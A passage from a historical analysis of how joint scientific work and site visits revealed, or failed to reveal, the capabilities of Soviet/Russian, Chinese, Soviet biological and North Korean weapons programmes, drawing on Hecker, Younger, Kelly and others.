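- Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later compared the readings with a library of American designs. Cochran heard that they had concluded it was a two-stage weapon using highly enriched uranium.
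- Soviet helicopters with neutron detectors found the warhead from about 70 metres. Months later, scientists in Moscow told Cochran that these helicopters spied on American ships and could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one.
- A truck-mounted detector from another Soviet institute failed to find the warhead from shore. The institute's director had claimed that such instruments could work at distances of kilometres.

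Cochran's team had concluded that such a short measurement would not reveal sensitive design information, but Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. The Livermore analysis suggests the laboratories had a point, although Cochran thought what the measurement revealed did no harm to Soviet security. The hosts had no filter like the one used on the cables, so they had to rely on a man timing the measurement with a watch.

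No right of inspection followed the experiment. Cochran wrote in 1989 that the US government had opposed it. That December, Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that nobody had found an effective way to verify a ban on tactical nuclear weapons at sea. In autumn 1991, George Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove such weapons from surface ships anyway, without inspections. The experiment remains a standard example of warhead detection. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) cites it when explaining how one might check a satellite for a warhead.

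### Experiment or thaw?

The order of events in 1988–90 fits the claim that joint work produced the right to measure, but it also fits the simpler explanation that better relations after Gorbachev came to power produced both. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls the project "a product of the thaw" and also says that it made ratification possible. Mikhailov thought the project's main result was the chance for personal contact with American nuclear physicists, rather than the monitoring procedures. Those contacts helped lead to the later projects between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

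Van der Vink and Paine doubt that verification was ever the real obstacle, and argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and exaggerated the technical problems to delay a complete ban. Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as advantages, because time spent on a method that could not police a complete ban would help delay one. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had gone along so as "not to offend" Washington while seeking larger arms agreements. Both men had a stake in the debate, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study that favoured seismic methods and Paine worked for NRDC, but Gaffney was on the other side and his account supports theirs.

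However, the Geneva talks were still stuck more than two years after Gorbachev took power. Negotiators could not rely on goodwill to decide how to model the rock or what the filters should block. In a statement on the day of the Shagan test (Reagan Library, 1988), Ronald Reagan said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive and "should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use". Moscow had not yet agreed to routine use, but later did.

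Comparing the case with others from the period helps to separate the two explanations.

| Agreement or proposal | Were relations improving? | Did a joint experiment come first? | Did a right to inspect or measure follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, 1976 | Yes | No | Yes, but without ratification until 1990 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Yes | No | Yes |
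| Threshold Test Ban Treaty protocol, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on nuclear weapons on ships, 1989–91 | Yes | Yes | No |

Joint experiments were not necessary for inspection rights. The 1976 treaty already allowed on-site measurements of the same general kind as CORRTEX for large groups of peaceful explosions, and the missile treaty gave inspectors far-reaching rights without a trial like Kearsarge. The Black Sea case shows that joint experiments were not sufficient either, and a later exercise supports this. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes how specialists from both countries met at Snezhinsk, Russia's second weapons design centre, in October 1998 to rehearse inspections under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. That treaty has still not entered into force, so nobody has been able to carry out such an inspection.

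The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. Political leaders decided whether to allow inspection, while joint work gave them procedures that both sides could accept and probably made it easier for them to agree. A stronger version would need a case in which scientists worked together despite bad relations and a right to inspect followed, and none of these cases fits that description.

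Negotiating records could also help show how much the experiments mattered. By December 1987 Moscow had accepted CORRTEX for one or two calibration explosions. If Soviet instructions show that it had also decided to accept routine use before August 1988, the experiments mostly demonstrated a political decision already made. If it decided afterwards and cited the results, the experiments helped bring about the decision. The reasons senators gave for approving in 1990 what they had twice failed to approve would also help. But the two governments never published the full yield data, although the Soviet side was apparently willing to. Under a schedule at the National Archives, the Energy Department's Nevada office will transfer its records of the experiment 30 years after the treaty ends.

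## What American scientists learned inside Russian weapons laboratories

The contacts that began with the Joint Verification Experiment grew into lab-to-lab cooperation that lasted from 1992 to 2014, long enough to test whether years of joint work give deep knowledge of a rival's capability. By their own accounts, the Americans learned a great deal about how Russian weapons scientists worked and how badly the Russian institutes were doing. They learned much less about warheads, which both governments mostly kept off the agenda.

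### Into the closed cities

Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the Soviet names for Sarov and Snezhinsk, did not appear on Soviet maps. In August 1990 Evgenii Avrorin, the chief scientist at Chelyabinsk-70, invited Shaner of Los Alamos and three Livermore scientists there for two days. They saw pulsed reactors, electron-beam machines and an explosives test site, and came home with a list of 13 subjects for joint work. That October, Mikhailov took Eilers and other American test-ban negotiators to Arzamas-16 for a day. Their hosts showed them an accelerator and a powerful laser, and told them that the institute had already shifted about 15 percent of its work to non-military purposes. The visits were guided and too short for the Americans to check such a figure.

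Hecker wanted to go too, but for more than a year he could not interest the US Energy Department in the idea. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, recorded in 2001, he said the intelligence from his 1988 talks with Soviet scientists in Nevada was worth millions of dollars. He recalled that American analysts knew so little about Soviet warheads that they mostly assumed the warheads looked like American ones, which he doubted.

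The US government changed its position in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and President Bush feared that its weapons scientists would go to work for Iraq, Iran or North Korea. James Watkins, the energy secretary, asked his laboratory directors how to keep the scientists at home, and Hecker suggested asking the Russians. The directors of the two Russian institutes came to the United States in February 1992. Later that month Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, visited both closed cities. Mikhailov told Hecker years later that he had arranged this so quickly by going straight to Boris Yeltsin.

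The programme's main purpose was to keep Russian scientists employed at home. Anything the Americans learned about Russian capability was a by-product and depended on which subjects both governments would accept.

### What published papers had already shown

The first joint experiments were in magnetic flux compression, the method behind the Pavlovskii generator that Los Alamos had copied. Andrei Sakharov in the Soviet Union and Fowler at Los Alamos both started work on it in the early 1950s. According to a Russian participant in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the method's founders apparently found no direct use for it in weapons, and open papers began to appear in the 1960s.

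Each side's papers influenced the other's research. *From Swords to Plowshares* (Younger, Fowler and colleagues, 1999), a joint American and Russian history of the work, says that a 1960 American report of magnetic fields of 10 to 15 megagauss stimulated the Soviet programme, which then reported 25 megagauss. One megagauss is 100 tesla, and hospital MRI scanners commonly use 1.5 or 3 tesla. In 1979 Pavlovskii's published results prompted new work at Los Alamos. In 1989 papers from Vladimir Chernyshev's group at Sarov prompted the Americans to study what they could do with a generator like his.

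Before any American entered Arzamas-16, Los Alamos already knew who the leading Russians in this field were and roughly what their machines could do. American intelligence had also noticed that the Soviet effort was large. But the Americans did not know where the work was done, because Soviet security rules made the Russians give their address in papers as the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian laboratory in Moscow. The Americans learned only in 1989 that Pavlovskii and Chernyshev worked in a secret weapons city.

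Soviet officials had also screened the papers. Stephen Younger, who organised the American side of the experiments, wrote in Los Alamos Science's *Russian-American Collaborations* (1993) that the Russians began to reveal the full breadth of their work only after the Soviet collapse. The field was still an unusually easy place to start, since the two sides had been reading each other's papers for decades. The visitors might have learned more in a less open field, but access would have been harder to get.

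### Generators and currents

In May 1992 Pavlovskii gave Younger a list of proposed subjects and asked for his comments by morning. Younger crossed out large parts of it because some subjects were very sensitive and others classified. In June the two sides settled on six topics and planned experiments on two of them. Los Alamos paid Arzamas-16 $100,000 to test one of Chernyshev's generators and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's high-field generators. A decade earlier, Los Alamos had spent almost $300,000 copying a single generator of a different type.

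Chernyshev's machine used flux compression to produce a very large electric current. The magnetic flux in a circuit equals its inductance, L, which depends on its size and shape, multiplied by the current, I. If an explosion crushes the circuit too quickly for much flux to escape, then

L × I ≈ constant

Halving the inductance therefore doubles the current. The magnetic energy, ½ × L × I², doubles as well, and the explosive supplies the difference.

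The Russians postponed the first test, planned for August 1993, because they were not ready. As a consolation they took the Americans to see the generator, a column ten feet tall, in the area where they assembled nuclear devices. The building was one of the most secret in Russia, and Younger recalled in Los Alamos Science that the generator stood behind so many fences that he lost count. Large technicians surrounded the visitors and bumped into anyone who strayed as far as twenty feet from the machine, so the Americans could inspect nothing else in the building.

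They returned in September and fired the generator with American measuring instruments attached. *Results of Russian/US high performance DEMG experiment* says the aim was to show that such a system could deliver many megajoules of energy in a fast pulse. *U.S./Russian collaboration in high-energy-density physics using high-explosive pulsed power* (1997) reports that the two institutes carried out more than 15 joint experiments in just over three years, with currents from 20 million to 100 million amperes. A typical lightning stroke carries about 30,000 amperes. In one experiment, a 100-million-ampere pulse drove a metal cylinder inwards with more than 20 megajoules of kinetic energy, about as much as the energy in five kilograms of TNT.

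### A shared measurement at Los Alamos

For the second series, in late 1993, eight Russians entered a security area at Los Alamos for the first time. They brought the metal parts of Pavlovskii's MC-1 generator but could not ship explosives. The Americans made the explosives, using a slightly different mixture, and supplied the firing system and electrical power.

Fowler, Christian and colleagues, in *The Russian-American High Magnetic Field Collaboration*, explain how the generator worked. A current of two million amperes in a coil created a starting field of about 16 tesla. A ring of explosive 30 centimetres across then drove the coil inwards, and its wires fused into a closed copper cylinder that trapped the field. One or two inner shells of fine wire each fused and trapped the field in the same way when the implosion reached them.

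Raising the field from 16 tesla to 1,700, a level the Russians reached routinely, requires shrinking the cylinder to about a tenth of its original radius, even if no field escapes. The Americans fired their detonators in parallel at 2,500 volts, whereas the Russians fired theirs in series from a 60,000-volt unit. The team therefore first tested part of the explosive ring to make sure the implosion would stay smooth.

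The Russians normally measured the field by how far it rotated the polarisation of laser light in a piece of glass, and the Americans by the voltage it produced in a small coil. The team used both instruments in the same shots and could compare the readings. They then found that a well-known high-temperature superconductor, when very cold, stops superconducting at 340 tesla, give or take 40. An earlier Los Alamos estimate had put the upper limit at 900 tesla.

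Younger thought that some Russian achievements from as early as 1967 were still beyond any Western laboratory in 1993. He said the Russians routinely used 200-megajoule generators and ran up to 200 high-energy experiments a year. He was seeking support for the programme and had reason to praise his partners, but the Americans did not have to rely on his word alone, since they had fired Russian generators with their own explosives and taken their own readings.

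Hugh Casey, who ran an industrial programme with the former Soviet institutes, said that technical information mostly flowed from the Russians to the United States, whereas in all his other foreign exchanges it had mostly flowed out. His programme, however, depended on Congress believing this. Critics feared the opposite about exchanges with China.

Driving a smooth implosion with explosives is close to what a warhead designer has to do, so the experiments gave the Americans good evidence of the institute's excellent general skills. But nobody had doubted that Sarov could design warheads, which it had been doing for more than forty years, and the experiments did not show what the Russians might build next.

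### Plutonium and paper records

Joint work revealed more new information when it turned to nuclear materials. During his visit in February 1992, Hecker asked the scientists at Arzamas-16 where they worked on plutonium, and they told him that work was done somewhere else. At Chelyabinsk-70, his hosts showed him their plutonium laboratory, on the third storey of a building, above the tritium laboratory. When he asked how they would find out within a couple of hours whether all their plutonium was there, nobody answered.

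Ron Augustson and his colleagues at Los Alamos worked out the answer over the next two years, mostly by talking with three scientists from Arzamas-16. Russian plants kept huge numbers of paper records, but nobody checked them, and they were not designed for taking inventory. If a plant had more plutonium than it needed to meet its production target, the staff put the surplus aside and sometimes lost track of it.

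In June 1994 Hecker asked Vladimir Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, how he knew nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin replied it could not happen, because the consequences would be grave. Hecker kept asking until Belugin said, "It's a problem." Official talks between the two governments had stalled over the same subject. Their exchange is the best evidence from the programme that long contact can bring out what a host is reluctant to admit.

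The Russians at first told the American visitors that they had no equivalent of Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory. In fact they had one in Moscow, the Institute of Automatics, and by 1996 it had joined the nuclear-materials programme. The Americans found this out because the Russians eventually let them, so the case does not show that they would have discovered an institute the Russians were determined to hide.

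*Russian-American MPC&A* (Augustson and Phillips, 1996) explains that the Soviet Union had relied on fences against outsiders and on "people control", meaning the KGB and harsh punishment, against insiders. This worked until the Soviet state collapsed. At Obninsk, southwest of Moscow, one research building held eight tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in small metal-covered disks. A thief could have pocketed several without fear of the radiation. At a reactor at the Kurchatov Institute, Hecker's party found a guard without a rifle, and some of the institute's windows had no bars.

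American and Russian engineers responded with radiation detectors, sealed entrances, bar codes and computerised inventories. At Arzamas-16 the Russians built a working demonstration within six months, about half of it with Russian equipment. The programme began there in 1994 and had spread to eight institutes by 1996. Augustson and Phillips put its budget at $2 million in 1994, $15 million in 1995 and $45 million in 1996. The last figure may be too high for this programme alone. In the round table in Los Alamos Science, Augustson gave 1996 figures that add up to the same total: $5 million for the laboratories' own programme, $10 million for work with the Russian nuclear regulator and $30 million for government-to-government work.

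Other documents support what the scientists reported. *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia*, a declassified American document from November 1994 that The Black Vault published in 2020, concluded that few if any Russian systems would meet American standards. However, it may have drawn on the same visits. The Russian American Nuclear Security Advisory Council's *Renewing the Partnership* (2000) found much less progress in accounting for nuclear material than in guarding it.

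Poor accounting of nuclear material limited what any visitor could learn. Russian officials in the early 1990s did not know how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium they had at a given site, so they could not have told the Americans even if they had been completely open. In South Africa, by contrast, inspectors had used operating records to work out how much bomb material the country could have made. Some Russian sites also accepted American equipment but would not let Americans install it, which led critics in Washington to call the programme a failure.

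### Hardship as evidence

The Americans saw how poor the institutes had become. Younger reported that everyone in the closed cities was growing food to survive and that the first signs of malnutrition were appearing. In 1996 a typical weapons scientist earned $30 to $50 a month. During the August 1993 visit, Belugin took Younger aside, with no security staff present, and told him that the government was not paying salaries regularly and the institute could not buy medicine for its children. He said that if America would not help, they would have to do something else. Younger told this to Senator Pete Domenici, who summed up the message in the Senate as "You're driving us into the hands of the Chinese."

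A satellite could not have recorded the conversation with Belugin, but he wanted American money and so had reason to describe the situation as desperate. The hardship also did not show how his scientists would respond to it. Joseph Pilat, a policy specialist at Los Alamos, said in 1996 that people had exaggerated the dangers of theft and of scientists leaving for other countries. Hecker had always thought that few would go to Iraq or Iran, because those he had met were patriots who had grown up in closed towns. He was right about the people he knew, but he also thought that a few might one day help another country over the internet without leaving home.

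### What stayed off limits

When Hecker brought home the list of subjects he had agreed on with the Russians in February 1992, Watkins approved only basic science. Work on nuclear materials had to wait for other agencies, and the National Security Council refused to let the laboratories discuss warhead safety and security without supervision. The Russians also had rules, and by 1996 they required visitors to Arzamas-16 to apply a month and a half ahead and hand over their cameras and computers at the entrance.

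These rules left the Americans with very uneven access.

| Kind of knowledge | Best access the Americans had | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific skill | More than 30 joint experiments by 1998 | Only in fields that both governments approved |
| Equipment | Generators that they bought and fired | The hosts chose which machines to show |
| Institutional health | Private talks about pay, shortages and records | The hosts wanted money, and conditions could change |
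| Warhead safety | Work on guarding and transporting warheads | This did not require anyone to look inside one |
| Warhead design | Talks about the early Soviet programme | Current designs were secret |

In *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, Roth (2016) describes how the Russian navy admitted a small number of Americans to its warhead storage sites to help improve security. The navy made them promise not to tell even their colleagues at home. The visitors could judge the fences, the guards and the navy's willingness to fix problems, but they did not need to know how powerful a warhead was or whether it would survive a fire.

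The most open conversation about weapon design concerned the 1940s. On Hecker's first evening at Arzamas-16, Khariton explained that the Soviet Union had copied the American bomb for its first test because the designers knew it would work and their lives depended on success.

### Hecker's claim

Hecker edited *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume collection in which more than 100 Americans and Russians describe their work together. In its closing essay, *Epilogue*, he claims that the two sides managed the dangers of the Soviet collapse "without compromise of either side's national security information". He adds that each side gained confidence in the safety and security of the other's nuclear stockpile.

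The precautions make the first part of Hecker's claim plausible. Younger struck out classified subjects before the work began, and the Russians watched their guests closely. But the participants were also interested in each other's secrets. Fowler enjoyed talking to Pavlovskii and suspected that part of the pleasure was that "each of us was trying to get information from the other". Hecker himself thought such conversations were worth millions to American intelligence. That need not contradict his claim, because an unclassified remark can be very useful to an analyst who knows little. But each side probably gave away more than its secrecy rules were designed to control, and the scientists could not know what the other country's analysts made of it.

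The evidence for greater confidence comes mainly from the participants, who say they felt it. They had spent years on the programme and wanted it to continue, so they are not neutral judges of what it achieved. Roth, who did not contribute to the book, also thinks the work reduced the risk of nuclear terrorism, but his review relies on their accounts. Hecker and two former directors of the Russian institutes originally planned to publish one book in both languages. In 2015 the Russians told him that politics would no longer allow it, and they planned a separate edition with their own introductions.

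An American who had watched a Russian engineer install a radiation detector had good reason to be confident that the building was safer. But watching the installation gave him no more reason than before to think he knew what the designers next door were working on.

### The end of access

In 1996 President Clinton issued a directive to expand scientific cooperation with Russia on the security of nuclear stockpiles and on monitoring a test ban. The Clinton Presidential Library has released records about it. Irvin Lindemuth, who had taken part in the experiments from the start, wrote in *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy* (2012) that the directive should have given the joint work a major boost. He warned that losing contact with Russian scientists could increase the nuclear danger. In *Lab-to-Lab* (2017), he describes frequent experiments in 1993–97, a decline, and then attempts to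 restore the collaboration in 2000–03.

The final break came in 2014, after the conflict in Ukraine began. The United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy, and Russia ended cooperation on nuclear security, partly because of older disputes. Both governments stopped their weapons scientists from meeting or attending each other's conferences. *Working with the Adversary*, a 2023 study by the American research organisation CNA, described the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia and China as dim.

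In March 2018 Vladimir Putin announced new weapons, including the nuclear-powered cruise missile and the underwater drone that New START did not cover. In his epilogue from two years earlier, Hecker expressed concern about Russia's more aggressive nuclear doctrine but mentioned neither weapon. The omission proves little, because anyone who had learned of a secret weapon could hardly have published it.

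There are better reasons to doubt that the joint work helped to predict these weapons. Frequent experiments had ended some twenty years before the announcement, and the work had concerned magnetic fields and the security of materials, not missiles or torpedoes. The Americans knew that the institutes had people with relevant skills, and Shaner had seen reactors at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1990. But an analyst who relied on what visitors saw in 1993, when the scientists were going unpaid, might have concluded that Russia could not afford such projects. The visitors' knowledge of the scientists' skills probably stayed accurate longer than their knowledge of money and morale.

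Declassified intelligence estimates could show how much the visits contributed. The most useful would be American estimates of Russian warhead design, pulsed power, plutonium stocks and the condition of the weapons institutes, from 1989 to 1991 and again from the late 1990s. Historians could compare both sets with what Russia later proved able to do. The Soviet collapse also opened archives, newspapers and borders, which could explain a more accurate second set, so historians would need the visitors' trip reports, some of which certainly exist, to see whether analysts had used them. Historians could also compare subjects on which the two sides worked together with subjects that stayed off limits. If estimates improved equally in both, the joint work added little that the United States would not have learned anyway.

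## Whether a host can hide what matters from scientific visitors

The Russian weapons institutes chose which generators their American partners saw, as any host of visiting scientists can. How much this misleads the visitors depends on what the host wants them to believe and on whether anyone could fake what they see.

### A floor but no ceiling

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has some advanced capability. Scientists visit the rival and see only modest work. A rival without the capability has nothing better to show, but a rival that has it might also show only modest work, say 80 percent of the time, to keep it secret. Out of 100 such rivals, 70 would have nothing to hide, and 24 of the other 30 would hide what they had. Visitors would therefore see modest work in 94 cases, and in 24 of those the capability would exist:

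(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 0.26

The visit lowers the estimate only from 30 percent to about 26 percent. If the host demonstrates the capability in a way nobody could fake, the estimate rises to 100 percent. Other assumptions about the host give different results.

| What the visitors see | Assumption about the host | Estimate after starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Modest work, one visit | Would hide the capability 80% of the time | 26% |
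| Modest work, ten visits | Decides once whether to hide it, and sticks to that | 26% |
| Modest work, ten visits | Has a fresh 20% chance of revealing it each time | 4% |
| Modest work, one visit | Wants to impress, so would hide it only 30% of the time | 11% |
| Advanced work, one visit | Could not fake it | 100% |
| Advanced work, one visit | Would show real work 20% of the time, or stage a fake 10% of the time if it had none | 46% |

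Repeated visits help only if each one brings a new chance that the host will reveal something by mistake. The host's motive also matters, because a modest display is more credible when the host government wants to frighten its rival.

A convincing display proves that a rival can do at least what it shows, but it cannot set an upper limit on the rival's capabilities. Uranium records let inspectors set such a limit in South Africa. Visitors who see one building, as at Sary Shagan, have no comparable records.

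### Guests at China's weapons sites

Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, was the first Westerner to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Hecker's history dates the trip to 1980 in one part and 1982 in another, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020), an interview with two later visitors, gives 1982. Agnew told his hosts he was interested in geology. He walked through the tunnels and took home some pieces of drilled rock, which Los Alamos wanted because the rock affects the seismic signal, as it does at the Soviet test site.

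In June 1988 Danny Stillman, who ran technical intelligence at Los Alamos, directly asked a visitor to the laboratory whether China had a reactor that could imitate the burst of radiation from a nuclear explosion. The visitor was Yang Fujia, a Shanghai physicist with close ties to the weapons programme. Yang said it did and pointed on a map to a place in the mountains, well to the west of the weapons sites the Americans knew about. When Stillman asked to see it, Yang told him to send his CV and a list of anything else he would like to visit. Thomas Reed, a former weapons designer who later wrote a book with Stillman, tells this story in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008).

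Stillman made ten trips to Chinese weapons sites between 1990 and 2001, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*. He saw the reactor and learned that an earlier one had started up 14 years before. He also saw X-ray machines for photographing implosions, which Reed considers as good as any in the world. At the time, Chinese designers had only one supercomputer that could run their two-dimensional simulations, and it was in a factory 1,300 kilometres from their Beijing offices.

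In June 1990 John Hopkins, who led the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, went to Lop Nur with his wife Adele, Stillman and two other intelligence specialists. The buildings smelled of fresh paint. When Adele Hopkins said in her hotel room that she would like some ice water, a man brought it within two minutes, and the couple concluded that someone was listening.

The Chinese hosts were eager to be understood. When a general saw Terry Hawkins, one of the intelligence specialists, pacing out a test tunnel, he offered to tell Hawkins the distance from the entrance to the bomb, which is a clue to the yield. If the visitors didn't ask the right questions, the hosts hinted at what to ask. They also took the visitors to small facilities that American intelligence had not known about.

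Hopkins thought China showed visitors its weapons work for deterrence, since a weapon cannot deter a rival who does not know about it. Until 1980, when China stopped testing in the atmosphere, foreigners could learn a good deal about the bombs by collecting debris from the explosions. After that the tests were all underground, and in Hawkins's view China had to invite people to see what it was doing. Reed suggests that Chinese scientists also wanted respect after decades of secret work, and that they may have used the visits to watch their visitors' faces for signs that an idea was right.

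A host with these motives has reason to show its strengths, so visits to it are better evidence than visits to a secretive host. The visitors still seem to have underestimated how soon China would catch up. Hopkins came away thinking that China was not far behind the United States in weapons physics but was far behind in engineering. He said in 2020 that in the 1990s China could not make warheads that combined the smallest size with the largest yield.

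In a recent history, *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Zhang uses new Chinese-language sources and finds that China could make smaller and lighter warheads than some outsiders had suggested. Schneider (2026) repeats some of Zhang's figures in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*. A warhead that China tested in 1992 weighed 210 kilograms and had a yield of 425 kilotons. Another, developed between 1992 and 1996, weighed 95 kilograms and had a yield of 95 kilotons. An earlier outside estimate put the weight of Chinese warheads of about 1990 at around 500 kilograms.

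Hopkins may have been right about what he saw in 1990, but his assessment may have been out of date by 1992. He may also have given too much weight to the equipment, some of which looked to him like a college student's work.

The public record of these trips is incomplete. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2008), the CIA objected to about 15 percent of Stillman's manuscript as classified, and a court agreed. The federation also says some specialists dispute parts of Reed's article, including a claim that China carried out non-explosive nuclear tests for France. What Stillman learned may therefore have been more valuable, or less reliable, than the published version suggests.

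### The test of 7 October 1994

In May 1994, after his first trip to China, Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for the US Energy Department on what Los Alamos had learned from its Chinese contacts. They concluded that China had designed its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. They also did not seem to be "one-point safe". A one-point-safe warhead produces no significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off at any single point.

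Later evidence fits this inference. According to Hecker's summary of Zhang, China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives in a nuclear device only in July 1996. Reed's list of Chinese tests, based on remarks by Chinese scientists, puts their first use in October 1993. Whichever date is correct, the warheads already in service in May 1994 are unlikely to have contained insensitive explosives.

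But Chinese scientists had told Stillman in 1990 that their warheads were not one-point safe, so the visitors did not have to uncover anything hidden to make the inference. The Chinese scientists also wanted American help with weapon safety, which gave them good reason to admit the problem.

Hecker returned in October 1994 with four colleagues and visited the weapons academy's headquarters in Mianyang. He found the scientists candid, even about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. They told him that China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its warheads safer before a test ban. On 7 October, during the visit, the academy set off a nuclear device at Lop Nur, which Hecker did not know at the time. Zhang reports that the test demonstrated the main principles of a more advanced generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile.

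The Independent's *China's nuclear test blast draws criticism* (1994) reported the same day that China's foreign ministry had announced the explosion without giving details and that an Australian seismological centre had recorded it. NORSAR's *The Lop Nor nuclear explosions of 10 June and 7 October 1994* (1994), a Norwegian seismic report, gives the time as 03:26 GMT and lists magnitudes from 5.67 to 5.90. Newspaper readers could therefore know that China had tested a bomb, but neither the announcement nor the seismic record showed why.

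The hosts' answer to that question was incomplete at best. Reed lists the explosion as a "safety and reliability test" and notes that several Chinese sources said they had finished developing weapons for the arsenal in September 1992. If Zhang is right, a misleading explanation reached the United States through friendly scientific contact. The hosts were vague about a strength they had reason to protect, although they had been frank about a weakness they wanted help with.

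American intelligence seems to have understood the purpose better. *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (Richelson, 2006) lists a memorandum dated 30 September 1994, a week before the explosion, in which two intelligence agencies connected China's faster testing with the modernisation of its weapons. The agencies drew on satellites, intercepted signals, published material and secret informants. They may also have used reports from Stillman's trips, so their success does not prove that the visits were useless.

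All these trips were guided visits. The Chinese wanted joint work and proposed studying the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions with Hopkins's group, but the Americans were not interested. The later lab-to-lab programme was limited to subjects such as nuclear security. Hu Side, who headed the academy in 1994, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked in that area. Even if those 100 had hidden nothing, the Americans would have worked with only one employee in 200. The Chinese case therefore cannot show whether joint weapons science would have revealed more than the tours did.

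### Inspectors and partners in Soviet biology

American and British teams in Russia had more rights than visiting scientists, and faced a host that was deceiving them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet research director, defected to Britain. He described a secret weapons programme inside Biopreparat, which the Soviet government had set up in 1973 as a civilian cover.

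*The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) covers the site visits that followed. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, was the only person to take part in all of them.

Mikhail Gorbachev invited the United States and Britain to see Biopreparat sites, and a joint team visited four institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the terms had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of important laboratories. At another institute, technical staff admitted researching a dangerous virus, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said suspicious equipment was for agricultural projects or for grinding salt.

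The three governments set more formal terms for the visits in the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with about 24 hours' notice, and could visit American and British sites in return. The main result was a second round of visits, to four Russian sites, in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them the visitors found traces of a weapons programme, such as large production areas built to survive an attack and space for weapon-filling lines.

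Russia used the detailed terms of the visits to limit what the Americans and British could see. The visitors were allowed only four sites in the round, and some suspect plants shared their grounds with other organisations. Russia counted each organisation as a separate site, so the visitors could see a neighbouring one only by giving up a visit elsewhere.

The military institutes stayed closed throughout. The agreement gave nobody a right to enter them, and the three sides never settled the rules for visits. Russia also insisted on matching access to Western sites, and the governments could not solve the problem of sites in other countries. The United States and Britain gave a confidential account of their past weapons programmes, but Russia's account fell well short of what they expected. Meanwhile, politicians turned their attention to other business with Moscow that seemed more likely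 to succeed. The process ended in 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington did not answer.

The attempt also caused problems for the inspecting side. Russian teams visited two sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, which feared exposing its commercial secrets and agreed to the visits only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes the industry's reaction contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the whole convention.

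Foreigners also gained access through joint programmes. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow offered former weapons scientists civilian work, and the American Cooperative Threat Reduction programme also covered the former biological weapons complex. Kelly says these programmes built some confidence that Russia was changing direction, dismantling facilities and keeping its scientists. But he writes that they "rarely" gave insight into past weapons work or convincing evidence that Russia was now complying with the Biological Weapons Convention.

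These programmes depended on willing partners and could not get into a military institute that did not want to take part. Many of Biopreparat's senior directors from the weapons years were still in charge, so people with something to hide could influence what foreign colleagues saw.

Kelly's judgement deserves some caution because he devotes only a few sentences to the joint programmes, gives no examples, and had spent years as an inspector. The trilateral agreement had called for long-term exchanges of scientists, which might have been a better test of joint work, but the governments never arranged them. On the evidence he gives, the site visits revealed more about the old weapons programme, while the joint programmes showed better whether its scientists had found other work. A fair comparison would set what foreign partners reported from Obolensk against what the inspectors recorded there,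 but the inspectors' reports were still classified when Kelly wrote.

### Two thousand centrifuges at Yongbyon

North Korea expelled its international inspectors in 2009. On 12 November 2010, it took Hecker and two colleagues from Stanford to a building at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes looking down from an observation deck at long rows of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. He had expected a few small groups, but the chief process engineer said there were 2,000 centrifuges.

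On all six of Hecker's earlier trips, North Koreans had denied having any enrichment programme. He had been inside this building in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for reactor fuel. His hosts said they had begun converting it in April 2009. Nobody outside North Korea had detected the plant, although foreign analysts were watching the site around it.

Satellites were more useful for detecting a new reactor nearby, which began as a large hole in the ground. An image from 4 November 2010 suggested that the hole was for a reactor, and American visitors confirmed this that week, as Hecker and Carlin (2012) recount in *North Korea from 30000 feet*.

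The engineer told Hecker at the start that the staff had not wanted to show him the plant but their superiors had ordered them to. Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy who had visited earlier that month, may have influenced those orders. According to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, Pritchard told officials in Pyongyang that outsiders would doubt their claim to be enriching uranium for peaceful purposes. He advised them to show the plant to inspectors, or at least to Hecker.

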